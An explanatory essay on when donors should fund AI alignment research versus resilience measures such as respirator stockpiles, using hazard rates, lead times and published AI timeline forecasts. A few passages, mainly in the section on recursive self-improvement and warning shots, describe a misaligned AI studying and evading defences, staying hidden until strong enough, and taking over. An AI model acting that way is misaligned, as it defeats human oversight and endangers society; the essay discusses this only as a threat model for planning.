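# When to Spend on Alignment Research and When to Hold Money for Resilience

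## Spending on alignment now or holding money for resilience later

Donors who want to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe must decide when to give as well as what to fund. They choose largely between two kinds of work. *Alignment research* aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Resilience* means measures that help society withstand or recover from harm whatever its source, such as stockpiles, secure software and backup food production. Research usually takes years to produce results, while donors may be able to buy some kinds of protection quickly. People therefore often assume that alignment money should be spent early and that resilience money can wait.

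Both kinds of spending prepare for *transformative AI*. Holden Karnofsky, writing in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), defined this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because readers tended to picture something much smaller, Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the change from the Black Death or from either world war. AI would be transformative if, for instance, it could double the pace of technological progress, or could take over if it were misaligned, pursuing aims its makers never intended.

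Nobody knows when such AI will arrive. A person's *timelines* are the probabilities they give to possible dates, such as a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 80% by 2050. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the evidence is too weak to determine the date and that wise planning must take this uncertainty seriously. For a donor, the date usually acts as a *deadline*, the unknown moment after which a given kind of spending can no longer help. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the deadline arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. At a steady hazard rate of 10% a year, a donor who waits five years to spend has a 59% chance of doing so before the deadline. Different purchases can have different deadlines. A safer training method has to exist before developers train the system that needs it, whereas a hospital's stored masks may still save lives after that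 system is trained.

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which may take days, months or years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. They expect this even if AI never enters a loop of improving its own software, and even if growth in computing power stops soon. The pace of takeoff matters to donors because it limits the *warning period*, the time between a clear sign that the deadline is near and the deadline.

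### What a grant buys

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applicants competed in the first round and 60 won grants. Awards ran from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*. One went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. The Stanford group's alternative follows a known probability distribution. The grant pays for tests at a meaningful scale, including tests of whether that predictability lets developers steer training towards aligned solutions and away from simpler,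 misaligned ones. A research grant pays for people's time and computing but offers only a chance of knowledge, and these tests may show that such steering doesn't work.

A resilience grant can buy equipment to store for a future emergency. The standard example is the elastomeric half-mask respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. *The Four Pillars*, a 2025 plan for defence against engineered pathogens, puts its price at roughly $20 to $80 and its storage life at more than ten years. Each mask typically removes 99% of incoming particles. If everyone wears a mask that also filters exhaled air, the two reductions multiply, and only one particle in 10,000 gets from one person's lungs to another's. At $50 each, $1 million buys masks for 20,000 workers. RAND, a US research institute, also recommends stockpiling enough of these masks for the vital workforce.

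*The Four Pillars* has a larger target of 30 million respirators for the United States for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. That is below its own price range and below the $20 to $40 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. The target therefore seems to depend on bulk production lowering the price, which may well happen, since some overseas manufacturers already advertise masks below $5.

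Software defence is the other common example of resilience. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) that OpenAI has committed $1 billion to AI tools, training and technical aid for operators of critical US services. Funders define resilience in different ways. Wojciech Zaremba's essay for the OpenAI Foundation, *Resilience in the age of AI*, counts protective equipment and software repair as resilience, but also "AI model safety", which includes alignment science. Under the narrower definition used for the timing question, AI model safety counts as alignment research rather than resilience.

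### The choice facing a donor with a fixed sum

Michael Dickens put much of the money from a job at a technology startup into a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for charitable giving. Dickens has had little income since and may never have much more to give. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) asks what share of the fund to donate each year when the date of transformative AI is unknown. A donor in this position can pay researchers or buy protection this year, or invest the money and choose later. Investing now to give a larger sum later is called *patient philanthropy*. Money held back to spend during the warning period is called a *reserve*.

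An earlier analysis, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, describes the basic tradeoff. Spending more now makes it more likely that enough research exists if AI comes soon, while spending later lets the money grow and pay for more research in total. Informed people disagree widely about which is better. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the period of explosive AI progress, though they think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give 5% of the present budget before the end of 2029, and proposes 30 to 50% instead.

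Deciding that one cause matters more than the other does not tell a donor how to divide the money. What counts is *marginal value*, the extra good that the next sum does on top of what people have already spent. It usually falls as spending rises, because sensible funders take the best opportunities first, and economists call this pattern *diminishing returns*. Suppose a donor has $3 million and scores each possible million on an invented scale:

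| | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Protection | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Spending all three million on research scores 12, and spending it all on protection scores 9. Spending two million on research and one million on protection scores 15. Research beats protection in every column, but the donor should still buy some protection, because the first million spent on it adds 5, while a third million spent on research would add 2.

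The same reasoning applies across years. Suppose the donor invests the protection million until it grows to $1.3 million. That buys everything the original million would have bought plus three tenths of what the next million would buy, for a score of 5.9. If the deadline comes first, the score is zero. The hazard rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile depends partly on *lead time*, the delay between spending money and having the protection or knowledge it buys. Diminishing returns also favour spreading gifts out, since each year has a limited number of good opportunities. Under Dickens's model, the aim is to give equal amounts every year until the deadline. For a whole community of donors, the EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* likewise recommends a mix of work aimed at near and distant dates.

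### Research first, protection later

Spelled out, the case for the common assumption runs as follows.

1. Alignment research has a long lead time, so money spent on it near the deadline buys little.
2. Resilience has a short lead time, so money spent on it near the deadline buys nearly as much as it would today.
3. Money held in the meantime earns a return, and its owner learns more about which danger is coming.
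4. Therefore donors should fund alignment now and hold the money for resilience.

Premise 1 has reasonable support. Newcomers need training before they can contribute. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay urging existing donors to give sooner, adds that organisations ideally need years to build a track record and earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies, and that it is hard to make up for those years later. Some research also has *serial depth*, meaning that it involves steps people must take in sequence, which adding staff cannot speed up. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord compares this to building a skyscraper, where the structure of one storey must be finished before the next is started. But he was less sure of serial depth than of any other effect in the essay, because the business examples suggested delays of a couple of years at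 most.

Premise 3 draws on what Ord calls *nearsightedness*, our poor ability to see which work will matter while the risk is still far away. Someone who prepares early may prepare for the wrong thing. But this applies to research at least as much as to masks. Ord, who then expected human-level AI in roughly 25 to 35 years, thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. For the early years, he advised putting more into working out the right direction and into *field-building*, spending that increases the number or skill of the people and organisations able to do the work later. On that view, early spending should go mainly to building the field and only partly to the research itself.

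### Three places where the argument may fail

Premise 2 treats resilience as something that can be bought at short notice, but much of it takes years to build. Even the respirator plan, published in 2025, allowed until the end of 2027 with a concerted effort. Institutions take longer. Zaremba notes that electric light reached Manhattan in 1882 and that making electricity safe, with testing bodies, wiring codes and circuit breakers, took decades. On this account, the equivalents for AI have to develop alongside the technology. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives a different argument for spending on resilience now: human intentions are often ambiguous, and agents individually trained for alignment can still do harm collectively, so waiting for a solution to alignment delays measures society already needs. That is a good reason to spend more on resilience overall,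 and to spend sooner where the harms are already here or the measures are slow to build.

Donors can take a middle course, *readiness spending*, by paying early for a tested design, a signed contract or an idle factory line so that a later purchase arrives sooner. *The Four Pillars* describes one candidate, triethylene glycol, a chemical used in natural gas processing whose vapour seems to kill airborne pathogens and to be safe to breathe. The United States already makes enough each year to treat all its industrial floorspace continuously. The safety and efficacy studies and a plan for redirecting the supply are still needed, and it would be better to start both before an emergency.

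Premise 1 is also open to doubt, because research may become cheap late. *AI labour* is research or engineering done by AI systems, which a funder buys by paying for computing time. If it can replace human researchers, a donor could skip years of recruitment and buy the work close to the deadline. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the popular claim that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time". It suggests that the claim may stem from a shortage of ideas, but grants that it has some logic. MacAskill, who leans towards waiting, worries that good philanthropy may depend on real-world learning that has to happen in sequence and that no amount of AI labour can speed up. Manifund objects more bluntly that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Whether buying AI labour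 late would work depends largely on whether people could check the results.

The third difficulty, which affects anything a donor puts off, is that spending takes time even when the money is ready. Somebody must notice the danger, choose a supplier, sign a contract and wait for delivery. This delay is a nuisance if takeoff lasts several years, but if it lasts several weeks, the reserve may still be unspent at the end. A donor who plans to wait therefore benefits from good warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the ability to evaluate AI systems and track trends in their capabilities among the investments that are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The same work could provide the warning a donor needs to spend the reserve in time.

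A rapidly self-improving AI system is the hardest case for late resilience because it may leave little warning and could adapt to defences. In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system does the research that makes its successor more capable, and the successor does that research faster, so the steps come closer together. The warning period may then be shorter than the time needed to obtain almost anything worth buying. Respirators can work against unknown pathogens because any pathogen has to enter a body physically, but an intelligent opponent has no such fixed route. It could study the defences and get around them, disrupt the payments and networks that emergency purchases rely on, or stay hidden until it was strong enough to win.

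*Will there be warning shots?*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that humanity "has essentially already lost" once it faces a rogue superintelligence. It adds that any disaster that could serve as a warning will almost necessarily come from a much weaker AI. The claim that humanity has already lost depends on the system being superintelligent by the time the conflict starts. A weaker misaligned system might still need an engineered pathogen or a software break-in to get its way, and stockpiled masks and patched software would make both harder. The companion's example of a disaster from weaker AI is a terrorist's AI-designed bioweapon, the kind of event people stockpile respirators for. The prospect of a rogue superintelligence is therefore strong evidence against buying resilience late, but weaker evidence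 against buying it early.

A donor can work through the decision in order. Lead times and the hazard rate come first, because together they determine whether waiting can be worthwhile for a given purchase. For alignment, the next questions are which research loses the most from delay and how much early spending on people and organisations multiplies later work. For resilience, the next question is how quickly each measure can reach the people who need it. The return on saved money comes after these, since it doesn't matter if the purchase arrives too late. The donor can then consider how other donors' plans change what each dollar adds. Holding a reserve makes sense only if there will still be something useful to buy in the last months. Published models, such as the one in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, are attempts to turn such considerations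 into a spending schedule.

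## How lead times and an uncertain deadline set the value of waiting

Suppose a donor has one dollar to spend on reducing AI risk and must choose which year to spend it. The donor can test whether to wait another year with a short formula that combines the return on savings, the lead time and the chance of being ready before the deadline.

### The expected value of a dollar spent in year t

If savings earn an annual return *r*, compounded continuously, a dollar saved until year *t* becomes e^(rt) dollars. At 5% a year, it becomes $1.28 after five years.

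If the lead time is *L* years, money spent in year *t* buys something that is ready in year *t* + *L*, which helps only if the deadline comes after that. Let S(x) be the probability that the deadline has not come by year *x*. It starts at 1 and falls over time. For a donor who thinks there is a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, S(5) = 0.8.

The remaining quantity is m(t), the good that a dollar spent in year *t* does if the purchase is ready in time. It can rise as people learn which work matters, or fall as other funders take the best opportunities. The expected value of saving a dollar and spending it in year *t* is the product of the three:

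V(t) = e^(rt) × S(t + L) × m(t)

If a project has a two-year lead time, held money earns 5% a year, the hazard is constant with S(5) = 0.8, and m stays at 1, then spending now is worth S(2), or 0.91. Spending in three years is worth slightly more, 1.16 × 0.8 = 0.93, because the investment gain outweighs the added risk of being late.

Whether to wait at a given moment depends on whether V is still growing. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating that sum gives

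growth rate of V = r + g − h(t + L)

Here *g* is the growth rate of m, and *h* is the hazard rate, defined as the rate at which the logarithm of S falls. So waiting is worthwhile as long as r + g is greater than the hazard rate at t + L, the year when the purchase would take effect. That rate may be very different from the hazard rate in the year of the gift.

For example, one donor might fund a five-year project today and another might fund the same project a year from now. Both would be too late for a deadline three years away and in time for one twenty years away. The delay matters only if the deadline falls between five and six years from now, and h(t + L) measures the chance of that.

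(The *h* in the formula is a continuous rate, which is a little higher than the chance of arrival within a year. A 10% chance within a year is a rate of 10.5%. The gap grows at the high end, where a one in three chance is a rate of 41%.)

The rule assumes that the lead time stays fixed while the donor waits. If better tools instead cut a five-year project to four and a half years over the coming year, waiting that year would delay completion by six months and add about half the risk of missing the deadline that the rule implies. Readiness spending shortens lead times like this, and AI labour that speeds up research would too. If the lead time fell by a full year every year, waiting would add no risk of missing the deadline.

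### Lead time alone does not decide when to buy

The common assumption from the previous section has alignment research coming first because it takes longer. The formula doesn't support that step by itself. If the hazard rate is constant, S(x) is e^(−hx), and the expected value becomes

V(t) = e^(−hL) × e^((r − h)t) × m(t)

Lead time appears only in the first factor, which does not contain *t*. A longer lead time reduces the purchase's value by the same proportion in every year, so it doesn't change which year is best.

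With a 10% hazard and a 5% return, a purchase with a six-month lead time keeps 95% of its expected value, while a five-year project keeps 61%. The five-year project must therefore do almost 1.6 times as much good if it finishes before the deadline to be an equally good buy. But delaying either by a year reduces its expected value by the same 5%, so under a constant hazard, a long lead time makes a project less valuable without affecting when to fund it. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* leaves out lead time, since money becomes research instantly in its model. For a donor with a constant hazard, that omission would change the estimated value of the research but not the spending schedule.

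If the hazard is rising, projects with longer lead times should be funded earlier, as is commonly assumed. Let H be the year in which the hazard rises above r + g, and let L be the lead time. The best time to spend is then H − L, so each extra year of lead time moves the purchase one year earlier. If the hazard is falling, the order reverses, because slow projects take effect in safer years and so lose less from delay than quick purchases do. The point at which a falling hazard drops below r + g is also the worst time to spend, so the donor has to compare spending immediately with spending much later.

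A warning also makes lead time matter, because the donor no longer has to choose the year in advance. Suppose a clear sign will appear *W* years before the deadline. A donor with a reserve can spend it when the sign appears and have the purchase *L* years later. If *W* is longer than *L*, the purchase is ready in time whichever year the deadline falls, and the money has earned a return in the meantime. Waiting loses nothing, provided a dollar still buys as much as before. If *W* is shorter than *L*, a donor who waits for the warning gets the purchase too late for it to be useful.

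In practice, the warning will be long enough only with some probability *q*. Let G be the factor by which the money will have grown by then, and *k* the effect of a dollar at that point relative to its effect today. Holding the reserve beats buying now if q × G × k is greater than S(L). Suppose a purchase made now has a 95% chance of being ready in time, and the money would grow by 20% before the warning. If the effect per dollar stays the same, the reserve is better when the chance of adequate warning is above 79%. If a rush of other buyers halves what a dollar can get, buying now is better even if adequate warning is certain. Expecting a long warning strengthens the case for waiting only for purchases with lead times shorter than that warning.

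### Ord's broad timelines

The rule needs a hazard rate for each future year, which a single date can't provide. Ord argues that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and most experts' own forecasts are wide. In leading estimates that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, the middle 80% of every forecast covered at least 50 years.

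Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting advanced AI early, has a wide range of possible dates. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. In the forecast that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with a 10% chance that it would come within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that.

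Yearly hazard rates can be calculated from S. Ord published the essay in March 2026, about 2.8 years before the current term ends. S falls from 100% to 72% over that time, which is a hazard of about 12% a year. In the next term S falls from 72% to 37%, or 17% a year, and in the term after that from 37% to 24%, or 11% a year. Because the hazard rises and then falls, lead time affects the best time to buy. The table shows how a one-year delay changes the value of three purchases, assuming a steady hazard within each term. One column assumes a 5% return and no change in what a dollar achieves. The last column assumes the donor also expects to learn enough each year to make a dollar 8% more effective.

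| Lead time | Chance of being ready in time | Hazard when it takes effect | Effect of delay if r + g is 5% | Effect of delay if r + g is 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12% | −6% | +1% |
| 3 years | 70% | 17% | −11% | −4% |
| 7 years | 36% | 11% | −6% | +2% |

At 5%, the donor should buy everything now. At 13%, the donor should still start the three-year project now but can hold the money for the instant purchase until January 2029, when the hazard jumps. This fits the common assumption. But the donor can also wait on the seven-year project, because the years of highest hazard will have passed before it could be ready. If transformative AI arrives in the next presidential term, that project will be too late whether it starts this year or next.

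Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord puts the chance that it arrives in the next five years at about 1 in 5, an average hazard of 4.5% a year. A 5% return roughly offsets that hazard, so the donor is almost indifferent between spending and waiting.

Ord applies the same 1 in 5 chance to writing a book. A book takes about five years to have real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and reach readers. So there is a 1 in 5 chance that it comes too late, which reduces its expected value by 20%. Ord used to think there wasn't enough time to write another book, but now thinks that argument was weaker than it seemed.

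The 80% helps determine whether the book is worth writing, but whether to start now depends on the hazard after year five. Ord's figures imply a hazard of 6 or 7% a year between then and 2038, compared with 3.5% over the first three years. With a 5% return, delaying the book by a year reduces its value by 1 or 2%, while delaying an instant purchase by a year raises its value by about as much. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, so a donor with Ord's timelines should mostly decide on other grounds.

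One of those grounds is neglectedness, meaning how few people and how little money already go to a problem. Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, and thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing late. This decline in neglectedness makes *g* negative in the formula. If funding for a field doubles in five years and the value of an extra dollar halves as a result, *g* is −14% a year, and the donor should spend now even if the hazard is zero. Learning raises *g*. If waiting 25 years would make research money ten times as effective, as Ord's 2014 essay suggested might be possible for some work, *g* is about 9% a year.

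The far end of the distribution shows why a donor can't assume m stays constant over long periods. After 2038, Ord's hazard averages just under 2% a year. A dollar that earns 5% for a century becomes $148 and still has a 10% chance of being spent in time, so by the formula it is worth almost 15 times as much as a dollar spent today. But this plan is 90% likely to be too late, which few people would accept, and it assumes that opportunities in a century will be as good as today's. Other donors' money also grows, and if the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to everyone's savings, g is −5%, which cancels the return. Any hazard above zero then makes waiting a mistake.

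### How forecasts from late 2026 change the answer

Forecasts have changed a lot in a short time, in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. The group then shortened its forecasts within three months of publishing a new forecasting model. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI is an automated coder if a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

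A larger jump came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now expect that during 2027 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

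Later that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with a more sceptical forecaster, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. According to Patel's summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research on a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil doubts that better software alone would keep the feedback loop going long enough to fit ten years of progress into six months.

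Patel's forecast has moved towards Kokotajlo's. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Patel now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. The forecast changed largely because Patel saw how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research resembles the well-defined problems AI now solves in mathematics, because companies care whether a new method works and don't need a theory of why. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*.

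The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts much later dates. It considered AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median date is 2050 if the milestone happens at all, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, have a median of 2047. They put the chance of the milestone ever happening at 80%, and the experts' figure is similar. Multiplying that figure by the experts' 25% gives roughly a 20% overall chance by 2039.

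The table converts these forecasts into average hazard rates and shows how a year's delay affects a purchase with no lead time, at a 5% return and with g at zero. Patel gave no probability, so that row uses a 50% chance by the start of 2030.

| Forecaster | Probability | Hazard rate a year | Effect of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | about 20% by 2039 | 2% | +3% |
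| Erdil | 20% before 2029 | 11% | −5% |
| Patel | 50% by 2030 (assumed) | 22% | −16% |
| Kokotajlo | over 50% before 2029 | over 33% | −24% or worse |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 within a year | 41% | −30% |
| AI Futures Project authors | 35 to 65% before 2028 | 38 to 92% | −28 to −58% |

The forecasts are for different events, some of which might come a year or more before AI is transformative in the sense that matters to a donor. Several forecasts also leave out deliberate slowdowns. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project says its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a donor has to adjust for the chance of a slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that pushes the event past 2028, a 50% chance of the event by the end of 2028 becomes 35%, and the hazard drops from 61% to 38% a year. Even after this correction, the donor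 should still spend now.

Only the panel's forecast makes waiting clearly worthwhile on investment returns alone, and there is reason to give that forecast less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These errors suggest moving a median of 2050 earlier, but 18 months is too short a period to show how far.

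Erdil's position is closer to the dividing line than the table suggests. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a probability of 10 to 20% over the next three years, which is an annual hazard of 3.5 to 7%. At Kokotajlo's hazard, the effect of a dollar would have to grow by about a third every year for waiting to be the better choice. That might be true of a few purchases whose design is changing quickly, but it seems very unlikely for spending in general. A donor who already shared Kokotajlo's view in January didn't need to change plans in November, because even a median of December 2030 implies a hazard of around 14%. New forecasts matter most to donors like Ord, whose estimate of the hazard is close to the return on savings.

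### What to do when the forecasters disagree

A donor who doesn't know which forecasters to believe should average their survival probabilities and then calculate the hazard rate from that average. Averaging the hazard rates directly gives the wrong answer for later years, because each year without transformative AI is evidence for the forecasters who expected it late.

Suppose a donor gives equal weight to two estimates of the annual hazard of transformative AI: 33%, roughly Kokotajlo's, and 2%, roughly the panel's. The combined hazard starts at 17.5%. If five years pass without transformative AI, the weight on the faster forecast falls from one half to less than a fifth, and the combined hazard falls to 7%. After ten years it is about 3%. With a 5% return, waiting a year reduces the value of an instant purchase by 12% and of a five-year project by about 2%, but raises the value of a ten-year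 project by nearly 2%.

So disagreement about timelines can reverse the usual order. If the people who expect transformative AI soon are right, the ten-year project will be too late whenever it starts. It can succeed only if those who expect it later are right, and then a year's delay does little harm. A quick purchase is still useful if AI comes soon, so delay reduces its value more. A single forecast can also imply a hazard that falls over time. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which implies a hazard of 27% a year before 2030 and 14% after it.

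This result accounts only for lead time and the deadline. Growth in a field, a fast rise in what a dollar buys, or a reliable warning could easily outweigh it. But a donor who expects no warning and holds back money for quick protective purchases is taking a large risk, larger than the risk of holding back money for slow research.

### Hedging towards early arrival

The formula assumes that a dollar ready before the deadline does the same good whether the deadline comes soon or late. Ord recommends hedging against an early deadline, because the world would be least prepared for it. This means putting somewhat more into work that produces results soon than the probabilities alone would justify.

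If money does more good under some deadlines than others, a donor can adjust the hazard rate by giving those deadlines more weight. Suppose a dollar does twice as much good if transformative AI arrives within five years, because few others will have prepared. Ord's 20% for those years then counts as 40, against 80 for all later years, which is a third of the total. Losing a third of the total weight over five years is an effective hazard of 8% a year instead of 4.5%. With a 5% return on held money, a donor who was nearly indifferent to waiting now has a reason to spend immediately on anything that would be ready quickly. For a five-year project, the adjustment changes the project's value but not when to fund it, because the extra weight falls on years before the project could finish.

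Betting on early arrival would mean giving all the weight to the next few years, which would make a five-year project look worthless. On Ord's numbers, such a project keeps 80% of its value before any extra weight is given to early arrival. Ord thinks governments hedge too little, but worries that people already working on AI risk may have moved from hedging to betting on early arrival. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time after they account for timelines.

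Ord repeated the argument in July, in an interview for Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), and kept the median of 2038. Ord said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that a person who could have 10 or 100 times as much impact that way should still do it. The 50% loss matches Kokotajlo's forecast from the March essay, which gives a five-year project about a 50% chance of being ready in time. The loss is larger on the November forecasts. A constant hazard of 33% would give the project only a 19% chance, so to be the better choice it would need to do more than five times as much good, if finished in time, as an instant purchase.

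Ord thinks individuals don't each have to prepare for every possible date, as long as the community does. Some donors can specialise in purchases that would help next year while others fund institutions that need a decade. Ord compares this to a town near a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan because it couldn't finish earthworks before an eruption next year. It should also start on the earthworks, because the volcano may stay quiet long enough for people to finish them.

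## Whether alignment research is worth more early or late

How long a donor should hold research money depends heavily on *g*, the yearly growth in the good that a dollar does. Donors can estimate *g* from prices when buying respirators, but estimating it for alignment research is largely a matter of judgement. Some well-informed people think late alignment research is worth ten or more times as much as early research. Their claim is about direct research, which produces knowledge, and not about the value of training researchers.

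### How early research goes to waste

In his 2014 essay, Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterward that AI was not the largest risk, or that a different part of the AI problem mattered more. Mainstream AI researchers may have been about to solve her problem anyway, or better policy may have been worth more than better technique. Her reasoning was sound, but someone who started ten years later would have known which of these was true, and might also have had tools that made the same work easier.

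These chances multiply, so early research can be worth less than a tenth of later research even if no single mistake is very likely. Suppose an early project has a 60% chance of addressing the right risk, a 50% chance of addressing the right part of it, and a 60% chance of being work that nobody else would have done. If later tools would also halve the cost, the early project is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9% of a later project that avoids all four problems. These numbers are invented, and Ord didn't derive the figure of a tenth from data either. But the breakdown is useful because projects differ on each factor. For example, a general theorem about learning systems goes out of date more slowly than a repair for a fault in one model, but companies are less likely to pay for the theorem.

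Expectations about AI have changed a lot. In a 2023 planning statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman recalls an earlier expectation that agents would compete and evolve intelligence in a way nobody could really observe. He adds that almost no one predicted how far language models would get. Someone who had spent ten years on the safety of evolving agents would have prepared for the wrong kind of system.

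Altman also reports that OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models, which fits Ord's point about later tools. Altman had an interest in this conclusion because it makes building stronger models look like part of safety work. One reader asked which work he meant. His statement cites InstructGPT and ChatGPT as examples of more steerable models, but people still disagree about how much they improved safety.

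### Research that loses value by waiting

*Course setting* is Ord's term for work that changes the direction of everyone's later effort. It is worth more when more of that effort is still to come. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, and a $1 million study leads it to move a tenth of its budget to work that is twice as effective. Publishing the study a year earlier adds the equivalent of $10 million of research.

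An estimate of how hard alignment is could change where a donor's money should go. *How hard a problem is alignment* argues that funding should rise dramatically if the problem is about the size of the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money. If alignment is close to impossible, the essay argues, the only rational course is to enforce a pause before anyone builds AI at or above human level. A donor would fund laboratories in the first case and advocacy in the second, so it is better to have some idea of how hard the problem is before spending most of the money.

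But setting a course takes evidence, some of which comes only from doing research. A reader who replied to Ord in 2014 compared this to software teams that build something small, see how it works and then decide what to build next. The reader also thought that doing interesting research attracts people who want to join in, whereas only talking about it attracts people who want to talk. Ord's essay had already accepted that some specialist research must come early, to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention, but he valued such work mainly for its effect on what people do afterwards. A donor who agrees would look for the smallest project whose result could change later spending.

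The other reason to start early is serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another. Suppose a safety method rests on five results, each of which takes a year and needs the one before it. A single team that starts six years before the deadline finishes all five, while fifty teams that start three years before it finish only three, however much money they have. Real research is usually less strictly sequential, because teams can try several routes to the same result and a partial answer may be useful.

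A long chain of steps matters most to a donor who plans to wait for a warning, because five years of sequential work can't fit into a two-year warning period, however large the reserve is. The longest chains may be in philosophy. People who want AI to act on human values may first have to settle what it means for a value to be mistaken, or what to do when moral theories conflict. If questions like these take many decades, it would be too late to start on them after a clear ten-year warning, even if transformative AI were a century away.

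But such long programmes will probably not finish in time. On Ord's timelines, a ten-year programme that starts now has a little under a 60% chance of finishing before transformative AI, and a century-long one has a 10% chance. If transformative AI instead has a one-in-three chance of arriving each year, the ten-year programme has less than a 2% chance. Progress may also depend more on evidence than on years of thought. Researchers tend to drop bad theories as evidence accumulates, and much of the evidence about AI comes from working with real systems. Once researchers can see what form advanced AI takes, they can study variations of it instead of preparing for every form it might take. This is a strong objection to early theories of how AI systems will behave, but a weaker one to early work on questions about values, which a more capable model doesn't obviously help to answer.

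### Christiano's factor of ten

In the thread on Altman's statement, one participant defends part of Altman's reasoning by quoting a comment Paul Christiano wrote elsewhere. Christiano thinks most safety research so far is worth less than a tenth of research done closer to catastrophe. He argues that as the risk gets closer, research becomes much more useful, and society invests more in safety and adapts faster.

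Christiano was writing about the value of time rather than the timing of grants. He asked whether faster AI progress does harm if it uses up easy advances that would otherwise come in a rush later. Suppose that, as a result, the world loses a year now and gains half a year later. If later years are twice as valuable for safety, the loss and gain are equal. He thought faster progress had probably been good on balance until around GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and bad since then.

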